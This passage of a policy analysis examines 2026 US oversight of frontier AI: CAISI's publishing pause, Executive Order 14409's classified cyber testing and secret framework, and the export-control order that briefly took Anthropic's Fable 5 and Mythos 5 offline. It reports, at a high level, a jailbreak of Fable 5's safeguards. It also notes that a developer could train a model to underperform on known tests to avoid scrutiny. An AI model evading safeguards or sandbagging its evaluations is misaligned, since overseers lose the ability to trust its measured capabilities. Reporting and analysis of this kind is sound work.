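CAISI's unstable leadership has been another weakness. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary in August that Fall had resigned, but also cited reports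 that the White House had forced him out. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director, and CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

These problems also affect the agreements. A company that hands over an unreleased model with reduced safeguards has to trust the office's staff, whose director changed repeatedly in 2026.

### The June instruction to stop publishing

In June 2026, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. The Wall Street Journal first reported the instruction, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized the Journal's story. The instruction came amid concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to continue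 testing and sharing results inside the government. Asked about the change, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the president's AI program "a whole-of-government effort", which did not explain the pause.

CAISI still published some work during the pause. It released its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17. Six days later, it and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In the 32-step simulated attack that the British institute had also used on Mythos, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The Associated Press's statement in November that the center had stopped publishing its research is too broad. NIST has since listed new CAISI guidance on responding to incidents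 during AI training and testing. It has also invited comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extent to which AI help improves what people can do.

Public reporting on tests of American models in their own right has largely disappeared. UK AISI lists joint pre-release tests with its American counterpart, published in late 2024, of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. From 2025 onward, CAISI's stand-alone reports were mostly about Chinese models, including DeepSeek's and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and American models appeared mainly as comparisons. So the June instruction reinforced an existing imbalance, in which the public learned most from CAISI about models it could have tested without any agreement.

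Even the reports on Chinese models have become narrower. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. Khanna complained that CAISI no longer did so. The GLM-5.2 assessment covers capabilities, security and safeguards but has no section on censorship or propaganda. Officials could argue that they are still following the plan, since it requires publication only "as appropriate".

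### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

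On November 8 the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The two reports may describe the same change at different stages. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. Its statement instead mentioned the president's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had requested from his council of science advisers.

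CAISI has never had legal independence, although the Associated Press called it an independent division. Its director has no fixed term and works under the head of NIST, who answers to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president. An informal reporting line therefore probably breaks no law. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the AI industry. Because most results are now confidential, outsiders would struggle to notice.

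Supporters reply that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June give this argument some weight. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department restricted it, but that the results had little influence on the decision. Still, a technical team can brief decision-makers without taking instructions from them, and none of the published explanations shows why better coordination required a new chain of command.

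### The case for secrecy and the case for publication

Some secrecy is necessary. A detailed account of how testers made a model write an exploit would show others how to do it. If CAISI published its test questions, developers could train on them and make the test unreliable. Published results might also reveal which model is best at a particular kind of attack before defenders had repaired their systems. CAISI also depends on developers' permission, and a developer that expects embarrassing publicity may share less or stop sharing.

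Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Kratsios and Cairncross in a June 26 letter to let CAISI publish its findings "to the extent possible", though he accepted that the NSA's expertise was essential for serious vulnerabilities. He argued that CAISI's findings help outside researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models, citing its 2025 work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models. A business choosing between an American and a Chinese system would presumably benefit from the same information about both.

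Five Democratic senators raised a different concern in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) of August 3. They argued that when the government restricts models under standards it has not published, customers and allies will start planning to avoid relying on American AI, possibly by turning to Chinese alternatives. They asked the administration which agencies evaluate models and what role CAISI has. These questions are evidence that officials had made little public. The senators' argument supports publishing the standards and the decision process, but not necessarily every test result.

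Officials could publish much of what they find while withholding the dangerous details. CAISI reported PortBench scores without releasing the tasks, and the Kimi K3 assessment gave the success rates of simulated attacks without explaining how to carry them out. Both that assessment and the one of GLM-5.2 appeared after the June instruction and dealt with hacking, the subject on which the case for secrecy is strongest. If the government can safely publish such scores for a Chinese model that anyone can download, it is hard to see why it could never do so for an American one, at least after the developer has had time to fix the flaws. The 2024 joint reports did not drive OpenAI or Anthropic out of the program, although models were much less capable then and companies had less to lose from disclosure.

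In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that outside assessors review results that must stay classified. She is concerned that the June order lets the director of the NSA both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. She suggests using federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. Their review would take extra time and would not inform the public, but it would give someone outside the NSA a chance to catch a mistake. The centers work under contract to the Defense Department, which also oversees the NSA, so they would be more independent of developers than of the government.

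## Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished testing framework of 2026

When NIST announced the three newest agreements in early May 2026, it described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI systems. CAISI lost the lead on June 2, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design a testing program for models with strong hacking abilities and gave NIST only a consulting role. Officials finished the program's rules, called the "voluntary framework", by the start of August, but the White House has kept them private.

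### How the lead moved to the security agencies

The change followed a dispute after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, national security officials argued that intelligence agencies, rather than a civilian standards body, should evaluate any model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office headed by Sean Cairncross, proposed a large evaluation center within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials objected that this would drive companies away from voluntary cooperation.

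Uren (2026) observed in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* that the administration's ideas still seemed to be in flux in mid-May. Days later, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported that the White House appeared to prefer the intelligence community. Some members of Congress wanted both the intelligence community and Commerce involved. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reported that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for spy agencies to lack early access to frontier models, but that he also wanted a role for Commerce. In June, Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA's.

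The main argument for having the NSA test models is its staff's skill. They regularly look for software flaws and handle classified information, and Defense One reported that they were already testing Mythos before the president signed the order.

Commerce's objection about trust has some force. A developer with foreign customers would probably rather give an unreleased model to a standards office than to a spy agency. The NSA also wants the models for its own work. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) quotes its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, as telling a conference in late August, "We want access to all the models." The article also cites New York Times reporting that the agency was using a version of Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks. The agency was also judging how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian,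 North Korean and Iranian networks. So the NSA decides which hacking abilities call for extra scrutiny and also has a use for them. Its tests may still be reliable, but this makes the conditions under which it receives a model more important.

The order divided the work among several agencies instead of creating the proposed intelligence center. Administration officials defend this by saying that AI affects many industries, the broadcaster KQ2 reported in August.

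### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, sets out the testing program. It works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to design the program. They had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of NIST.
2. These agencies develop a classified benchmarking process, which is a set of secret tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities".
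3. The director of the NSA determines the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director must first consult the national cyber director, the science adviser and the director of CISA.
4. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
5. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The framework must set terms for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.
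6. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that will get early access.

The Treasury is listed first among the lead agencies, but neither it nor NIST is among the bodies that the NSA director must consult on the threshold. The order is less clear about who applies the threshold to a particular model. The sentence that assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director follows a phrase about setting the threshold, and step 4 refers only to the federal government. The law firm Arnold & Porter reads the order as giving the NSA the final say on individual models too (*New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, 2026). The drafters probably meant this, since they named no other official for the task.

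Designation places no duty on the developer. It identifies the models that the government would like to see early, and it is also meant to give defenders a head start. If a hospital's software supplier can use a powerful model several weeks before criminals can, it may find and fix the flaws that they would have exploited. The order also directs CISA to help federal agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

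### Counting the 30 days

Suppose a developer plans to release a covered model to trusted partners on March 1, 2027. Government access could begin as early as January 30, the maximum of 30 days before release. The developer could also offer only ten days, starting on February 19, or refuse access altogether.

The order counts the 30 days back from release to the partners, although news reports often say only "before release", which suggests public release. If the partners in this example had exclusive access for six weeks, the public would get the model on April 12, 72 days after the government first saw it. The developer might well keep training the model or change its safeguards during those six weeks, and section 3 does not call for the government to examine it again. If a developer skipped the partner stage and sold the model directly to the public, the order would give no clear date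 to count from, although officials would presumably use the date of sale. Section 3 also does not cover the months when a developer may already be using the model internally.

Gizmodo obtained an earlier draft of the order that would have let companies give the government access to their models up to 90 days before wider release. Trump called off the signing on May 21, reportedly because he feared the order would slow American companies in their competition with China. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser until March, helped persuade Trump to wait and dropped his opposition when the period fell to 30 days.

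The shorter period makes disagreements harder to settle. Government testers may rate a flaw as more serious than the developer does, or prefer a different repair, and even an agreed repair takes time. The order does not address what happens on day 31 if the tests are unfinished. The Brennan Center concludes that the developer could apparently go ahead over the government's objections, though it might face legal and financial consequences. Section 3 seems to support that reading, since it gives officials no power to extend the period.

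### The disclaimer in section 3(c)

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models, whether a company is still building them or is ready to share them with others. An agency therefore cannot cite section 3 as its authority for making a developer wait for approval.

The clause does not change officials' powers under other laws. It also applies only to mandatory requirements, so an official may still ask a company to delay a release. Arnold & Porter adds that the order does not specify consequences for staying out of the program, which leaves agencies room to create incentives for joining. The firm thinks voluntary standards could later become requirements in areas such as procurement. Critics regard such informal pressure as de facto licensing.

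The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points to a tension within section 3. The section's disclaimer rules out an "FDA for AI", but the section also creates a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a workable licensing system would need. If Congress later made testing compulsory, the agencies would already have part of what they needed to carry it out. However, section 3 provides only for the test and sets no rule about what must follow from the result.

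### What the order leaves out

Compared with the Biden administration's reporting rule, Trump's order asks for more and can compel less.

| Feature | Executive Order 14110, section 4.2 (2023) | Executive Order 14409, section 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Computing power used in training | A classified measure of cyber capability |
| Whether a developer can check its own status | Yes, by calculation | Not with certainty; it has to ask the government |
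| What the developer provides | Reports, including results of its own tests | Access to the model |
| Obligation | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | None |
| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, and evasion of human control | Cyber threats |

The order contains no public definition of a covered frontier model. It also sets no test for biological or chemical weapons, which CAISI's voluntary evaluations do cover, or for a model that escapes its developer's control. A model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a pathogen could fall outside the program because it would not meet the NSA's threshold, though CAISI might still test it under its own agreements. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from "AI safety", such as making systems act on human values, to "AI security", which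 includes protecting them from attack.

The order does not require any agency to publish results, or even the number of models it has reviewed. It sets no penalty for a developer that declines to take part. It directs the Justice Department to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI for illegal hacking, but the hacking laws create no testing duty for developers.

The order also provides no new funding. As the Congressional Research Service notes, the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its fiscal year 2027 budget, and it is unclear from the order what resources the benchmarking will need.

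The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, doubts that the lead agencies can do the job. By its account, the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. CISA had been without a Senate-confirmed director since Trump took office, and the White House proposed to cut its budget by a further $700 million. The institute thinks the Treasury was meant to fill the resulting gap in leadership. It argues that the Treasury understands the threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead the government-wide response to AI.

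This criticism probably applies more to the work that must follow the tests than to the tests themselves. The NSA can supply much of the technical skill and largely escaped the staff cuts, although the Brennan Center says that a political purge of the agency's leadership in 2025 may have weakened it. But a secret finding that a model can break into hospital networks helps the hospitals only if somebody warns them and supplies a fix. That work falls largely to CISA and the Treasury's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle. In August, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, presented the clearinghouse as a success of the order, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). He said it would let AI-discovered flaws be reported on a scale that older systems could not manage.

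### What is known about the framework

On Monday, August 3, a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline but would not describe its contents or say when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went over the text with a larger group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

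Most of what outsiders know about the text comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which cites people briefed on that Tuesday's meetings. They said that the text defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". If their account is accurate, the definition differs from the order in excluding models that anyone can download, and possibly in covering national security risks beyond hacking.

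The same people said the security rules would require the government to keep submitted models in high-security environments, restrict employees' access and log in detail who used them. These precautions address a Congressional Research Service warning that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. Officials from several agencies would take part in each review. They also encouraged companies to submit models that were as close as possible to the public version. Testing a nearly final model reveals more about the product people will use, but it leaves less time to change the model if the results are bad.

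The exclusion of open models is a large gap. A developer can withdraw a closed model or block a user who abuses it, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Testing an open model can therefore prevent harm only before release. But the administration has a competing goal. Cairncross told a security conference that week that he wanted American open-source models to become the world's preferred choice, CyberScoop reported. A voluntary program would also do little about the many strong open models from China. Companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and Chinese developers do not care about that. This does not justify leaving out American open models.

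By late August it was still unclear whether the program was running. Kosiba mentioned "a lot of conversations" with frontier developers but did not name them or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. Defense One noted that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on government computers or testing a model for security flaws. The order lets the framework restrict how the government may use a submitted model. Because the framework is unpublished, nobody outside the program can tell whether the NSA may use a model for its own operations or only test it.

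### The government's reasons for secrecy

The order makes the benchmarking process classified. The reasons for keeping CAISI's test questions private also apply here. In addition, a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them to stay below the threshold.

Those reasons apply less well to the framework, because it deals with procedure and the order does not classify it. The White House official who spoke to Axios said only that the administration had no obligation to "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone, and did not claim that the text was classified. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) confirms that the order does not require publication. Officials may therefore withhold the text, but the lack of a requirement does not explain why they should.

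Cairncross has defended the program's design more broadly, arguing that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours, and that the government needs a flexible structure for sharing information with industry. AI changes quickly, so this is a serious argument against fixing technical thresholds in a regulation. It is a weaker argument for keeping the policy secret, because officials can publish a flexible policy and revise it as often as they like.

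Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that some in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefings would not volunteer because they knew too little about the terms. A developer that did not attend the August meetings cannot easily judge how well the government would protect its model. Many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the program, as Axios's sources expected, but one of them could build a covered model next year.

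### The questions that remain open

On September 9, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked Trump to release the framework. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could help those companies influence the system and entrench their models.

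Critics have been most concerned about how a developer can find out whether its model is covered. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that a company should be able to predict this before a training run ends. She cites export controls on encryption, which for decades used published key lengths while the government's assessment methods stayed secret. The comparison supports some disclosure, but hacking ability is much harder to measure than key length. De Mooy accepts that computing power, the obvious substitute, is only a rough screen, because later training can make a model more capable without much additional computing. Publishing the types of ability that trigger review would be more realistic than publishing a single number. It would still miss a danger she raises separately, that several AI agents working together may be able to do things that none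 could do alone.

De Mooy also wants the government to set a firm time limit, after which a developer could release its model unless officials invoked a specific law. Developers are formally free to do this already because the program is voluntary, but a published limit would make it harder for officials to prolong a review through informal requests. She also wants the government to explain its decisions in writing and allow appeals to another authority. Without such a procedure, a company that disputed its designation might struggle to get a court to hear the case, because the designation has no direct legal effect.

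The choice of trusted partners has received less attention, although early access to a model that can find unknown software flaws is valuable to any company. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organizations with access in early August and found no published criteria for selecting them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organization does. A company that runs part of the power grid, for example, could then show why it qualified. This seems to be one of the easier reforms, because publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the classified tests.

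The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which the administration secretly grants early access to the Republican National Committee before an election and denies it to the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anyone has planned this, and it would fit poorly with the order, which ties early access to secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure. But the order gives nobody a right to enforce that purpose in court, and without a public list of partners, such an abuse might never be discovered.

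It is also unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners. In October, Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not determine whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The question matters most to Britain, because a restriction could stop its AI Security Institute from helping American developers.

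The five Democratic senators who wrote to the administration on August 3 asked about many of the same gaps. Their letter's nine questions include whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking, how a company can submit evidence or appeal, and how officials will tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. Perhaps the most pointed question concerns changes to a model that officials request informally while a company faces possible export controls. The senators asked which law allows such requests and how agencies record them. Without a record, neither Congress nor a court could easily establish later what the government had demanded.

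The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. That period ended in early September, and CBS News (2026) reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished. It had still not been published when Conner's article appeared on October 13, and the White House does not appear to have released it since. The senators could only request an answer, because individual members of Congress have no power to demand documents. A committee with jurisdiction could subpoena the framework, but that would normally need the support of its chair or a majority of its members, and Republicans control both chambers.

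## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models

While the agencies were still designing the voluntary program, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power against one developer, Anthropic. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a license before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, and no court appears to have ruled on whether it was lawful.

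### From the letter to the withdrawal

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program.

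Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Bloomberg obtained a copy and reported that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary (republished in News Times, 2026). A willful violation of the export law can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

Anthropic disabled both models for all customers within hours, although the letter did not require it to cut off Americans. The company did so because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and the letter took effect immediately. Its other models stayed available.

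The department eased the order in a second letter on June 26. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that on June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks" they now presented. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Although Mythos 5 no longer required a license, Anthropic restored access only for the approved American organizations and said it was still coordinating with the government on wider access.

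### The reported jailbreak

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its contact in the administration was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

David Sacks, who was no longer the president's AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. He said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon operable (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and officials turned to export controls as a last resort. Sacks also wrote that the administration hoped the company would fix the problem and return Fable to general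 release as soon as possible (InfoQ, 2026).

Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that applying a general standard of recalling models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases.

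After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic said that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, removing Fable 5 did not deny attackers the abilities shown in the report. The results do not prove that the safeguards would have held against a different technique. Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. It also described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people. The government therefore had good reason to care whether the safeguards worked, but it has not published the evaluation that led it to conclude they were inadequate.

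Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to the company, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That finding would weaken the case for the order, but CAISI has not published its assessment.

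### The law behind the letter

BIS gets its export powers mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which it applies through the Export Administration Regulations. The June 12 order was an "is-informed" letter, so it bound Anthropic as soon as it arrived, without a published rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The article considers the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, but not the use of a private letter.

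Under the regulations, releasing controlled "technology" or source code (the instructions a programmer writes) to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

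- **50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)**, part of the 2018 act, lets the department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the regulations** lets BIS tell a company that specific exports need a license because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries. China and Russia are among them.

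### Is a model "technology"?

In the regulations, "technology" means information required to develop, produce or use some other item. A blueprint for a missile part qualifies because someone can use it to make the part. Mayer Brown points out that the letter does not say what item Fable 5 or Mythos 5 supplies such information for. If the department meant to control the models themselves, rather than their weights or source code, it was doing so for the first time.

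Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit the definition best. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put some model weights on the control list, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and never enforced it. BIS formally repealed the rule only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The entry for weights was therefore apparently still on the control list in June 2026, but the department did not base the letter on it.

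Whether the weights count as software or technology matters more inside the United States than for copies sent abroad. Section 744.22(b) covers any item subject to the regulations, including ordinary software, so emailing the weights to a military laboratory in Beijing would be an export in either case. But the deemed-export rule, which applies inside the United States, excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. If the weights count as software in that form, Anthropic could let a foreign employee in San Francisco work with them without exporting anything. The government therefore needed the "technology" label to apply its order to foreign employees in the United States.

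### Does using a model release it?

Most of the people the letter covered never receive the model's weights. They send a prompt to Anthropic's servers, often through an API (an interface that lets other software call the model), and get an answer. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the model's capability reaches other countries while the technology stays in the United States.

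BIS's past positions make it hard to call this a release. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Companies have also read BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 to mean that using cloud-hosted software is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on BIS's website in June.

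The government could argue that a user can extract much of a model's ability without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, which a skilled person can sometimes do. The regulations still do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the possibility of laborious extraction does not seem to be enough to make access to a model an export. Distillation also requires so many queries that it would justify limits on bulk use more easily than a ban on every foreign user.

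Rozenshtein offers a better defense of the order, which he considered "facially plausible" before the letter became public. An answer from the model may itself be technology if it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. The answer would clearly be released, because the user receives it. But he adds that a ban on all foreign use would then have to be a precaution, justified only if the company's filters could not stop the dangerous answers. Harvard Law Review objects that the letter named the models rather than any kind of output, and that answers the model has not yet written are at most potential access.

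The table applies these arguments to the people the letter covered.

| Person | What the person receives | Fit with the export rules |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign employee who works with the weights | The trained model | Good if weights are technology; poor if they are object code |
| Foreign user in the United States | Answers to prompts | Poor, unless an answer contains controlled technology |
| User abroad | Answers to prompts | Poor under the bureau's published opinions, with the same exception |

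In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items under its authority. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein take the bill as a sign that existing law does not give BIS this power. Their inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could use an exception for widely disseminated software. This argument looks weaker because the company would have to claim that it had published the model, which conflicts with its best argument, that users never get a copy.

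### Can the department act by letter to one company?

The two legal grounds have different weaknesses. Section 744.22(b) clearly allows a notice to a single company, but it concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries. The letter covered every foreign person, including a Canadian lawyer using Fable 5 to draft contracts. The department could reply that a ban limited to a few countries would not work because a Chinese intelligence officer can easily open an account through Canada. That argument supports some controls on allied countries, but it is less convincing for foreign employees whom Anthropic has already vetted, and the department exempted those employees two weeks later.

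Section 4817 has no such limit on countries, and it too lets the department impose an interim control by informing a particular person. But the control must concern a technology that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. In 2018, BIS requested comments on a list of candidate technologies that included AI, but requesting comments on a whole field falls well short of identifying two models that did not yet exist.

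Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House raised this point on June 18 in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process and, if not, what allowed it to skip those steps. They also asked what facts supported the finding on military intelligence and whether officials had tested other developers' models against the same standard.

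Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, answered part of this at a House hearing in July. He said there had been no interagency review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but BIS does not necessarily consult them before it sends an is-informed letter. BIS can therefore impose a license requirement with less agreement from other departments than it needs to grant a license. Kessler seems right about section 744.22(b), but he did not answer the members' question about section 4817.

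Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call, referring to reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the administration. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI made such assessments for the department. Transformer had reported that CAISI's test results had little influence on the decision. Without seeing the evaluation, outsiders cannot tell which account is more accurate.

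### What a court could review

The export law limits the courts' role by exempting most of the department's work from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires public comment on new rules and lets judges set aside arbitrary decisions. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but the second claim is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a case about a Chinese textile maker on an export blacklist, the federal appeals court in Washington required the company to show that the department had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute.

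Section 4817's identification process is probably the best candidate for such a limit. The argument about "release" depends largely on the department's own regulations and past opinions, so a judge might find BIS's reading strained without finding that it violated a clear command from Congress. A challenger would also have to defeat both legal grounds, since either alone could support the order.

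Anthropic complied and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23 to have the order vacated and signaled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, which a related emergency-powers statute protects from control. The first argument looks stronger because the 2018 act does not contain that protection.

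The withdrawal a week later made a ruling less likely, because courts generally do not decide disputes that have ended. Courts make an exception when a defendant stops voluntarily and could easily start again. To invoke it, Legion could cite the June 26 letter, which kept open the possibility of new restrictions. Even so, the order cut off customers for 18 days, and a court would have had to act unusually fast to help them in that time.

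### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. OpenAI said it had shown the government the models' capabilities before the release and was limiting access at officials' request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned to open the models to everyone that day.

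The request followed concerns in the White House offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, which relayed a report by The Information. Officials believed a staggered release would let intelligence agencies find threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the models. According to the report, the administration would approve customers case by case. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that officials approved a list or simply received one.

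On July 8 the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch after a 12-day restriction, Axios reported. Neither OpenAI nor the government identified a law that required the company to wait, and Executive Order 14409 does not provide for official clearance of a public release. OpenAI described its participation as voluntary, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's case. But OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and people defending computer networks.

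### The argument over de facto licensing

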